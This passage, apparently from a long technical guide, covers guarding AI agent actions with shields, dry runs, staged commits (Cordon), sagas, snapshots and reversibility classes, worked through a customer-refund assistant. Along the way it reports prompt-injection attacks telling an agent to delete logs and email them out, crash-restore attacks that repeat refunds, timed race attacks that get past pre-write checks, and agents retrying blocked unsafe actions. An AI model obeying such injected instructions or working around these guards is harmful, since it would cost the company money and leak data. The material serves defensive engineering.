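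The same shield controlled the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models, each at two temperature settings. None of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. Without the shield, a hidden instruction to delete logs and email them out succeeded in 31 of 39 attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model at the lower temperature. With the shield, none succeeded, and the model still completed 55.3% of its tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal it often went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. At the lower temperature, the smallest model always began with a forbidden call, and every episode ended in a safe halt with the task incomplete. These results show that the shield works against one kind of injected instruction in a sandbox its designers built, but not how easily an engineer could choose the right facts for a real company's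 systems.

The guarantee holds only if those facts include everything about the past that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that recorded confirmation, a statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. Passing the test doesn't prove the facts are sufficient. The method also assumes that stopping is always safe, which isn't true for refunds. If the assistant halts at $200 while the automatic refund is still possible, the billing system can bring the total to $250. A builder would have to mark those two states as harmful before using the method.

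### When the environment changes

All these guarantees apply only to environments that fit the model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, any observation that the model excludes leads to a "paradise state", which counts as a win for the agent's side. A shield built exactly this way would permit every action from then on. A builder should change this so that an excluded observation, such as a second automatic refund, makes the shield block further refunds and alert someone.

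The shield can't detect a change before it has an effect. In Baheri and Wei's method, listing an outcome that never happens only makes the shield more cautious, but omitting one that can happen breaks the guarantee.

Even a planned change can turn winning states into lost ones. Suppose the company raises the automatic refund from $50 to $100. The two states at $150 with the automatic refund still possible also become lost, leaving 16 winning states. Software can recompute the shield almost immediately, but a customer who has already received $150 that day is now in a lost state, and no shield can guarantee that their refunds stay within the limit. The company therefore has to make the change at midnight, when the totals return to zero, and have the new shield running by then.

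## Previewing and staging actions before they take effect

A shield judges an action by its catalog entry, so it can't allow for an effect that the entry omits. A builder can depend less on the catalog by finding out what an action would change before the change becomes real. Engineers call this a dry run, but they use the term for methods that establish very different things:

| Kind of dry run | What it can establish | What it misses |
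|---|---|---|
| The real system computes the change without making it | The system would accept this request now and make these changes to its own records | Whatever other programs do in response; values that don't exist yet |
| The action runs on a private copy | What the action did to everything in the copy, including effects missing from the catalog | Effects outside the copy; differences between the copy and the original |
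| A language model predicts the outcome | Nothing for certain | Any effect absent from the prediction |

### Previews from the real system

Terraform is a tool that creates and changes cloud servers, databases and networks to match a configuration file. Its developer, HashiCorp, explains that `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make without making them. If the user saves the plan and later applies it, Terraform makes only the listed changes. A person or a program can therefore check what will happen, as long as the agent can run only the approved plan. However, phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* shows that a plan prints "(known after apply)" for values that the cloud provider hasn't assigned yet, such as IP addresses, so nobody can check a rule about those values in advance.

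Kubernetes, which runs applications across groups of machines, has a similar feature called server-side dry run. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server processes the request as usual, filling in default values, validating the request, and passing it to admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can alter or refuse it. The server then returns the result without saving it.

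Even a preview, or dry run, can have side effects. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* gives the example of a quota controller that changes the available quota when it examines a request. Kubernetes therefore processes a dry run only if all admission controllers declare that they have no side effects during one. Like a catalog entry, this declaration could be wrong.

The preview also stops where the server would save the result, and much of the work in Kubernetes happens after that. Knative, a project for running applications on Kubernetes, warns that a server-side dry run starts no containers and contacts no external systems. An application that crashes on startup could therefore pass the dry run.

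The billing system could offer a similar preview that returns the customer's new total and the text of the receipt. It wouldn't show whether the bank will decline the payment. It would also miss the finance department's $20 goodwill credit, because the database trigger that adds the credit runs only when the data changes.

### Private copies and predicted outcomes

Running the refund on a copy of the billing database would reveal the goodwill credit, as it does when the builder tests the catalog. The builder has to cut the copy off from the payment processor, or the trial run will pay out real money. The trial run then can't show whether the bank will accept the payment.

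If no copy of a service exists, a language model can predict its response. ToolEmu, a 2023 research system, used a language model to simulate tools so that researchers could look for risky agent behaviour without building each tool. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still lists predictive "world models" as a fallback for external services that offer no versions to branch from. Prediction is useful for finding problems during testing. Before a real action, a predicted problem can be a reason to refuse, but a prediction that nothing will go wrong is weak evidence, because a model without information about the finance department's trigger, for example, has no basis for predicting the goodwill credit.

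### How Cordon stages a task

A dry run discards its result. Staging keeps the effects in a private copy or queue, checks them, and then commits them, which makes them real. *Cordon*, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), does this for a whole task at once. In their main example, an agent investigates a system failure:

1. The agent reads application logs that contain an API key, which is a password for programs. Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
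2. The agent runs a command that summarises the failures. Cordon records that the summary comes from the logs. This link remains even if the exact text of the key no longer appears.
3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the problem. Cordon puts the file in "shadow state", a private layer over the real files. The agent can read the note in later steps, but nothing outside the task can.
4. The agent sends a message to the on-call team's Slack channel. Cordon holds the message in an outbox, along with its destination and a record of the data behind it.
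5. Cordon checks everything together. If the rules don't allow data derived from secrets to go to that channel, it discards the note and cancels the message. Otherwise it moves the note into the real workspace and releases the message. It can also hold one action until a person approves it.

Each call looks reasonable by itself, and only the path from the logs through the summary to Slack reveals the leak.

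Before committing, Cordon records the staged changes so that it can finish or undo the commit after a crash. It can't do this for a message that may already have been sent, so it resends a message only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for audit or compensation.

### What Cordon's tests found

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect, such as a secret in an outgoing message or a mass deletion. With no protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. They then tried nine kinds of existing defence on five tasks each. These stopped 14 of the harmful effects, detected five after they happened, and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

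The researchers wrote the tasks around harms that Cordon can detect, and tested their own adaptations of the other defences. The results therefore show that Cordon solves the problem they designed it for, but not how often that problem occurs in ordinary work. In one instructive case, a routine-looking helper command added data to the settings for remote logins. This change wasn't visible in the tool request, but it appeared in the shadow state, and Cordon blocked it without needing a catalog entry that listed it in advance.

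Tasks took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon, 31.4 seconds when every risky action was approved, and 23.6 seconds when Cordon rejected them. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, Cordon's runs were about a quarter faster than unprotected ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to cutting harmful tasks short, so a company shouldn't expect them on harmless tasks. Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of running time, again excluding approval waits, and this share is a better guide to the overhead.

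Cordon didn't noticeably reduce usefulness on ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it was 100% either way. Chen and colleagues don't state how many tasks these parts contained, so small losses could have gone unnoticed.

Discarding staged changes worked better than undoing changes that had already taken effect. Cordon discarded the staged changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. A Git reset typically left 73 differences behind because Git restores only the files it tracks. After the reset, the agent couldn't continue correctly in any trial.

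### Branching files and databases

Cordon's prototype copies the working files before it runs a command, so commands take longer to start in a large workspace. A branching file system avoids this delay by sharing all files with the original workspace and copying a file only when the agent changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents such a system, BranchFS. It creates a branch in under 0.35 milliseconds whether the original workspace has 100 files or 10,000, and commits small changes in under a millisecond.

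An agent can try several fixes in parallel BranchFS branches. Once one branch commits, the others become invalid, so the system never has to merge conflicting changes. But discarding a branch doesn't take back anything the agent sent over the network. A link inside the branch can also lead to a real file outside it, so anyone using BranchFS for safety has to block such links.

Databases are harder to branch at the speed some agents need. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared several branching databases and found that none could support its agent workloads at scale. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon keeps reads fast, but takes 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. In a 1,000-step search described in *Agentic Data Environments*, Neon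 completed 3% before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches. DoltgreSQL, a version of Dolt, completed 17% in two hours.

These tests represent agents that explore hundreds or thousands of alternatives. A company checking one refund or one database change needs only a single short-lived branch, so these limits matter much less.

A branch must also include everything the task depends on. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent tries out new table layouts from a running Python program. If only the database branches, the program keeps outdated information about the tables, and if only the program branches, the trial changes reach the real database.

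### The gap between check and commit

Suppose a customer has received $100 today and the assistant previews a $50 refund. The preview shows a total of $150, which leaves room for the automatic refund. If the automatic $50 refund goes through before the assistant's refund commits, the preview is out of date, and the system has to decide whether the assistant's refund may still go ahead.

A time-of-check to time-of-use race occurs when the environment changes after an action is checked but before it takes effect, in a way that invalidates the check. Staging can make this more likely, because an action that waits for approval may commit hours after its check.

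Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such races in 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of the tasks, they judged that the correct sequence of calls could contain a race, because a later call assumes that what an earlier call read hasn't changed. When GPT-4o planned the same tasks, 55 of its plans contained a possible race. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number only to 53. These figures count possible races, not cases where something actually changed between the two calls.

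Lilienthal and Hong also report that the share of executed runs with a race fell from 12% to 8% when they combined their defences. The starting figure is probably so low because an automatic detector counted the races, and it recognised only 14% of the vulnerable plans. One of the defences merges two calls into a single tool. This cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, which makes a race less likely but doesn't prevent it.

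To close the gap completely, the system has to check and write in one indivisible step. For the refund, a single database command can do this:

```sql
UPDATE daily_refunds
SET total = total + 50
WHERE customer = 812
  AND total + reserve + 50 <= 200;
```

Here `reserve` is 50 while the automatic refund is still possible and 0 afterwards. If the condition fails, the database changes nothing and the assistant may not pay. This command re-tests the rule. A simpler guard, a version check, gives the customer's record a number that goes up with every change, and refuses the refund if the number has changed since the preview. The two guards can reach different decisions:

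| After the preview | Total | Reserve | Version check | Re-testing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $100 | $50 | Allows | Allows |
| The automatic $50 arrives | $150 | $0 | Refuses | Allows |
| A colleague refunds $50 by hand | $150 | $50 | Refuses | Refuses |
| A colleague refunds $150 by hand | $250 | $50 | Refuses | Refuses |

When the automatic refund arrives, the version check rejects a refund that would bring the total to exactly $200, whereas re-testing correctly allows it. When the colleague refunds $150, the customer is already over the limit, and re-testing prevents a further payment. The command also rejects a further refund after the colleague refunds $50, because it applies the shield's rule and the automatic $50 refund may still come.

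Version checks are common because they need no knowledge of the rules. For example, HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, discards a saved plan if anything changes the recorded state before someone confirms the plan (HashiCorp, *modes and options*). *AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a less strict system for agents that work on long tasks. It rejects an outdated result unless it can rebuild the proposed change from the current state and the change passes every check again.

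### How precise the guards are

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often such guards block safe writes in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They implemented 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and had a second program change the data between the agent's check and its write. In one example, the agent is about to publish a data snapshot. An audit note changes the snapshot's version but not whether it is fit to publish, while a failed validation changes both.

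| Guard | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change | Unsafe writes under the stated conditions | Other hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse after any change in the system | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Refuse if the record's version changed | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Re-test the rule | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

The 80% depends on what share of the harmless changes touched the record itself. The researchers chose that share, so a company's rate could be quite different. The last column shows the weakness of re-testing, which can detect only what somebody has written into the rule. For example, the rule for granting a role didn't mention that an approval can expire, so the guard accepted an expired one. The version check caught this because the expiry changed the record.

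All three guards missed changes stored elsewhere. In one case, the agent deleted a file just after another job had started to depend on it. The database recorded that dependency in a separate table. Adding a lookup in that table worked if the other job had already committed its change. When the deletion and the change overlapped, the lookup missed the new entry and the deletion went through in all 100 trials. Zheng and colleagues fixed this by making both programs take the same lock first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. The refund command likewise works only if the billing system and the finance staff also record their refunds in `daily_refunds`, and if the automatic refund changes `total` and `reserve` in one step.

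A separate check just before the write does not fully protect against changes made between the check and the write. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into that gap, the check allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, no better than having no check. When changes came at random times, it allowed them in at most 0.2%. Such a check may be adequate against accidental changes, but an attacker who can time a change could still get past it.

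The model must not supply the version number either. When the guard used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but there were none when the surrounding software stored the number. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record's version.

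Like MENTOR's advice, a clear refusal notice helps an agent avoid repeating a blocked call. When the researchers told four small open models that a version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. This fell to 1.6% when the notice included the failed condition and its current value. A guard would still refuse the repeated attempts.

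### Missing replies and unread change lists

Some effects happen before anything reaches the outbox. Even a call that seems only to read data can have an effect, such as when the identity service texts the customer a code each time the assistant requests a check. Cordon blocks network access by default for the commands it runs. It either rejects a tool that can't provide a description of its effects or records the tool as outside its guarantee. For tools outside the guarantee, the builder is relying on the catalog again.

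Queuing an action also delays its reply, which the agent may need. Suppose the assistant has to email a customer to say whether a refund went through. While the refund is in the outbox, there is no result to report. The builder can split the task so that the assistant commits the refund, waits for the bank's reply, and then stages the email. But if a check then rejects the email, the money has already moved and only compensation is possible. If the email needs only a reference number, the gateway can fill that in when it releases the message. A simulated reply would be risky, because the assistant might tell the customer that the refund went through and the bank might later decline it.

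A preview also fails if nobody examines it. According to HashiCorp's *Command* page for `terraform apply`, Terraform normally shows its plan and asks for approval, but the `-auto-approve` option skips the approval step. Approving a 300-line plan without reading it provides no more protection than using that option.

Software should therefore check the list first and leave people only the decisions that need judgement. In one of Cordon's test cases, a cleanup command would have deleted many files, all within a folder it was allowed to change. Cordon counted the staged deletions and cancelled them all because they exceeded a set limit. Cordon also ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so approving one email doesn't also approve the refund queued behind it.

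## Undoing actions, and gating those that cannot be undone

A builder can't stage every action, and people sometimes discover a mistake only after it has taken effect. What the company can do then depends on the kind of effect:

- **Exact restoration** returns the system to its earlier state. If the assistant overwrites a private note and a copy of the old version exists, the company can put the old version back.
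- **Compensation** is a later action that offsets the first without restoring the exact prior state. Charging a customer $100 after a mistaken $100 refund balances the account, but both payments stay on the customer's statement.
- **Irreversible effects** allow neither. Nobody can make a customer forget an email that contained someone else's address.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist. The actor must already have the right to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A refund meets only the first condition. The company's ledger shows what happened, but the company can't write to the customer's bank account, and the customer already has the money.

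### Transactions and sagas

A database transaction is a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. The database can cancel a transaction and use its log to restore the old values exactly, but only until the program commits the transaction. When Waghmare and Sufi changed data through an SQLite tool, the tool committed the change before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

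A program could keep one transaction open for a whole task, but the database usually locks the data the transaction uses, so other programs have to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) examines jobs that take hours or days, such as processing insurance claims. It cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks, where transactions block each other, grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the number of records a transaction uses would make deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

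Their solution is the saga, which splits the job into a sequence of ordinary transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. Each one commits as soon as it finishes and releases its locks. Every step *T*ᵢ except the last has a compensating step *C*ᵢ. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

- The whole job succeeds: *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ.
- The job stops after step *j*, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order: *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

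If a step fails halfway through, the database rolls back that step as usual before the compensations begin. The last step needs no compensation because the job is complete once that step commits.

Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a customer who reserves seats on several flights. The compensation for a reservation subtracts one from the flight's count of reserved seats. It must not restore the old count, because other customers may have reserved or cancelled seats in the meantime.

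The drawback of a saga is that other programs can see and act on its unfinished work. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the shop's supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Compensation leaves these effects in place unless the shop's policy requires otherwise. The resulting state is consistent, but it may differ from the one that would exist if the sale had never happened.

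A saga can also recover forwards. The system saves its position between steps, and after a crash it restarts from there and completes the remaining steps. This works only if each remaining step eventually succeeds when retried.

### Putting the email last

The refund assistant's work could form a saga with four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add $100 to the customer's total for the day | Subtract $100 |
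| 2 | Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark |
| 3 | Send $100 to the customer's bank | Try to get the money back |
| 4 | Email the customer | None needed, because this step is last |

If the bank declines the payment in step 3, the software removes the mark from the order and subtracts $100 from the total. If the billing system has paid its automatic $50 refund in the meantime, the subtraction correctly reduces the total from $150 to $50. Writing back the $0 read in step 1 would erase the automatic refund from the record. The shield would then permit another $200, and the customer could end the day with $250.

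The assistant sends the email last so that no later step can change the result it reports. If it sent the email first and the bank then declined the payment, the company could only send a correction. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a correction for a letter sent by mistake and a stop-payment message to the bank for a cheque. They note that a transaction that fires a missile may be impossible to undo.

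Once the payment succeeds, the software should recover forwards. If the mail server is down, retrying the email makes more sense than reversing a correct refund. Steps 1 and 2 therefore need reliable compensations, and step 4 must be safe to repeat.

The order helps only if the software waits for each step to finish before starting the next. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) includes this requirement in a formal model of agent tool calls, which issues calls one at a time and runs compensating actions in reverse order if the task fails. An agent that sends the payment and the email at the same time could still announce a refund that the bank declines. The builder can prevent this by putting all four steps inside one typed tool, so the model cannot change the order.

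### Why reversing a refund may fail

Suppose a bug sends $100 to the wrong customer. Compensation means requesting the $100 back from someone who may have spent it, closed the account or decided not to cooperate. The assistant's handles permit refunds but not charges, so another person or program has to make the request. The finance department's trigger has also added a $20 goodwill credit, which stays in place unless the compensation reverses it too.

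*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore treats a compensation as a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. Like an unconfirmed refund, a request to recover the $100 may have gone through even if it returns an error, so the software has to check its status before trying again.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent task that commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the task's effects so that no invalid side effects remain. This guarantee is too broad, because a builder can provide it for changes to the company's own database but not for money in someone else's account.

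Garcia-Molina and Salem also consider compensations that fail because of a bug. Running the same code again will probably produce the same error, so the system can neither finish the job nor undo it. A programmer can supply a different implementation of the step, or a person can fix the fault and let the saga continue. They consider manual repair inelegant but practical, because a waiting saga holds no locks and doesn't delay other programs. For the refund assistant, a failed reversal should go to a member of staff, and the shield should count the $100 as paid until the money comes back.

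### Snapshots for coding agents

Coding agents mostly change files, and file changes are easier to undo than payments. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that runs listed harmless commands, such as `git status`, directly and blocks listed destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the workspace. If the command ends with an error code, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

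In 20 attempts at each of four kinds of command, the sandbox always did what it should. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but this doesn't match the paper's timings. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Most of the extra time went on copying a 250 MB workspace, so a branching file system such as BranchFS should greatly reduce the overhead.

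Relying on the error code is a more serious weakness. A command that deletes the wrong folder normally returns a success code, and the sandbox then discards the only copy of the lost files. To undo mistakes that someone discovers later, a builder has to keep snapshots for longer and check the resulting files.

As Yan acknowledges, restoring a snapshot can't un-send a request to an external service, any more than discarding a branch can. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, the sandbox has to tell the provider to shut the server down. It therefore needs such a compensating action for every external call it permits.

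*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 provided even partial rollback. It notes that external effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the system it changed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds that compensating for actions becomes harder when several agents' actions interleave, since one agent may have built on an effect that another needs to undo.

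### When a restored agent repeats itself

Restoring an agent can also cause harm. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint of the assistant's conversation and working state at noon. The assistant refunds $100 at 12:01, and the harness crashes at 12:02. When the harness restarts from the checkpoint, the restored conversation doesn't include the refund, so the assistant may issue it again.

*ACRFence* (2026) treats this as a possible attack, since anyone who could make the harness crash might collect the same refund several times. A related attack uses the restored state to revive a credential that the agent has already used up. ACRFence defends against both by keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally change between runs, such as timestamps. There are three possible results:

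- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the tool.
- If the amount or recipient differs, it blocks the call, shows the earlier record and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch.
- If the call reuses a spent credential, it informs the agent before the attempt.

Using a language model avoids having to describe every tool by hand, but the model could mistake a repeated refund for a new one. The evidence is also preliminary. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), ACRFence established the threat with a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues. *Resume Means Resume* specifies correct resumption in a machine-checked model and measures how well five agent frameworks conform to it.

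A billing system that already uses an identifier to pay each refund only once also prevents these repeats, without relying on a model's judgement. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems that suppress duplicates in this way and concludes that a local log alone isn't enough. For example, the harness could crash after the bank pays but before the log records the payment. The billing system itself has to save the identifier in the same transaction as the refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes that if an outside service keeps no such record, the company can't create one just by saving requests on its own side.

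The identifier must also be the same after a restore. If the harness generates a random identifier at 12:01, the restored harness will generate a different one, and the billing system will treat the repeat as a new refund. The broker can instead build the identifier from the ticket and order numbers. The shield's state should also stay outside anything the harness restores. If the checkpoint includes the customer's running total, restoring it removes the $100 from the count.

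### Finding the undo step automatically

Writing a compensation for every tool takes work, and several projects have tried to reduce it. GoEX, an early design and prototype from the University of California, Berkeley in 2024, let a person judge an action after the agent had taken it. It relied on undoing actions where possible and limiting the potential damage elsewhere. In 2025, Chang and Geng presented SagaLLM, which applied sagas to planning by several cooperating agents.

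*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for prompting a language model to choose each compensating tool and its inputs. If the model invented an account number, trying to undo one mistaken payment could create another. RAC bases its compensations on a log instead.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be undone. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the description. An inverse that works only under a condition also scores *w*, provided the condition currently holds. A compensation scores

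*w* × (1 − loss)

where the loss represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05, the score is 0.855. Irreversible effects score zero. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo path.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, domain and defence. They compared POLAR with no defence and with their own simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation registry. These are some of the average task rewards, where 1 is a perfect score:

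| Model and domain | No defence | SagaLLM-style registry | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.291 | 0.403 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| gpt-oss-120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.211 | 0.213 |

POLAR improved the average in eight of the 18 combinations, and the SagaLLM-style registry improved it in seven. Both helped mainly weak models and often hurt stronger ones.

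Even POLAR's gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In one test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. None of the tools had one, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The small Qwen model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR could use every kind of undo. A weak agent may score better on this benchmark when it changes less. The reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

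In the retail tasks, POLAR blocked gpt-oss-120B 150 times from returning delivered goods, because the description classed a return as an external side effect. But customers can be entitled to return goods. The same rule would give every payment by the refund assistant a score of zero, which would prevent the assistant from doing its job.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi mostly use reversibility to decide when a person must approve an action. They define five classes and suggest a policy for each:

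| Class | Definition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | It meets the three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
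| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without approval |

An action with several effects belongs to the highest class that applies. A deployment can lower a tool to R1 by saving the prior state first, but if the save fails, the tool returns to its original class. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

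Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers: 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools outside R0 are in R4. A refund could count as R2 if the company can limit the cost of a mistake, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete command doesn't establish this.

The classes measure how reversible an action is, not how much harm it could do. A thank-you email to a customer is R4 because the company can't recall it, so the suggested policy would require approval for every email the refund assistant writes. A $200 refund to the wrong person might be R2 and do more harm. A company would have to combine the class with limits on amounts and recipients.

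Reversibility can also vary between deployments of the same tool. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into an ordinary form, but Safari did so only if the page had saved the text.

### What the replay showed

Waghmare and Sufi tested their approach on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from AgentDojo and τ²-bench by counting the calls at which each policy would have stopped for approval. A simple read/write rule stops before every call that changes something. Once the agent has read data, their session guard also classifies any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

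In 47 runs, the attack reached its goal, and in 29 of these the researchers could link it to a particular action:

| Policy | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read/write rule | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard stops 11 more attack actions than the simple rule and makes nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating web visits as possible disclosures. If web visits count as ordinary reads, the guard covers only 18 actions, the same number as the simple rule. Treating them as possible disclosures is reasonable because a web address can carry data out.

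The guard probably adds more requests for agents that browse. Of the 1,209 harmless runs, 1,112 came from τ²-bench, where the two policies produced the same number of requests. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the guard raised the number of requests from 34 to 47 across 21 harmless runs.

Both policies would also interrupt most work. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the session guard without a request for approval. A replay can't show whether people would have refused the attacks or approved them without reading the requests.

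The registry's class labels are drafts. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. For most of the tools, he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches, so even the matches aren't independent confirmation. He disagreed most about R1, the class that matters most for undo, agreeing with only one of the registry's 31 R1 ratings in the sample, compared with 30 of its 34 R4 ratings. A builder should test any claim that an action is restorable before letting an agent rely on it.

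### Erasing a colleague's work

An undo can restore the earlier state perfectly and still do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then sometimes had a second writer change it before the undo. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, with the same result in all four test files:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if nothing changed | Merge the versions |
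|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

When the file stays as it is, the agent's mistake also remains, and a person has to sort out the two edits.

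The same thing happened with other tools. In one Git test, a colleague committed a change after the agent did. The standard command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, the agent created a table, and another program added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's earlier state exactly but destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a success.

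The undo command for a changed database value can include a condition so that it restores the old value only if the agent's value is still there. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this preserved changes that a second writer made after the agent. But the second writer always finished before the undo began, so the tests don't cover changes made during the undo.

### What rollback changes for a shield

Rollback can't repair a violated safety property, so recovering $50 the next morning doesn't undo a breach of the $200 daily limit. Rollback can help with rules that forbid a state only because of the harm it would cause later.

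Suppose a coding agent edits the settings file of a payment service, which reads the file at midnight each day. To enforce the rule "the file is always valid", a shield has to check every edit before it happens. The company may need only the weaker rule "the service never loads an invalid file". Under that rule, an invalid file at 3 p.m. is recoverable, because the shield can restore the last valid version before midnight.

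The builder adds the restore to the safety game as a move that the shield can make. A state with an invalid file is in the winning region if the shield can complete the restore before the service reads the file, whatever the environment does. If checking and restoring the file take at most two minutes in total, the shield can let the agent edit freely until 11:58 p.m. It must then block further edits, check the file and restore it if necessary.

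Several conditions have to hold:

- The restore must be certain to succeed. A bank can decline to reverse a payment, and the game assumes that the environment will do so whenever that breaks the rule. A mistaken refund therefore never becomes a recoverable state.
- Nothing may act on the bad state before the restore. If an administrator restarts the service at 4 p.m., it loads the invalid file early. The environment model must include such restarts, or the builder must prevent them.
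- A program must be able to recognise the bad state. If the file is valid but contains the wrong exchange rate, a format check won't trigger a restore.
- The agent must have no way to delete or alter the snapshots. The snapshot store and the restore program become part of the trusted base.

Restoring a file must not erase other people's work, so the shield should either undo only the agent's changes or block other edits to the file while the agent is working on it.

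Disclosure never meets these conditions, because the harm can happen as soon as someone receives the information. Deleting a message may prevent more people from reading it, but it can't undo the disclosure to those who already have. The shield therefore has to allow or block any email, upload or web request that might carry private data before it is sent.

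## Measuring the assurance gained and the usefulness lost

Typed tools, a shield, staging and rollback all restrict what an agent can do, and each can also prevent useful work. Before a company relies on them, an assessor has to establish what they guarantee and how much useful work they prevent. The assessor can check the guarantee by examining the system and trying to break its assumptions, but has to measure the lost work by running the agent on tasks the company needs done.

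### Stating the guarantee and testing its assumptions

The assessor starts by writing the guarantee as a sentence that includes its assumptions. For the refund assistant, it could read: whatever the model writes and whatever text it reads, no customer receives more than $200 in refunds in a calendar day, provided that

- the assistant can pay customers only through the shield;
- the only other refund is one automatic $50 payment per customer per day;
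- a refund call never pays more than the amount it states;
- the shield's running total includes every refund it has approved that day.

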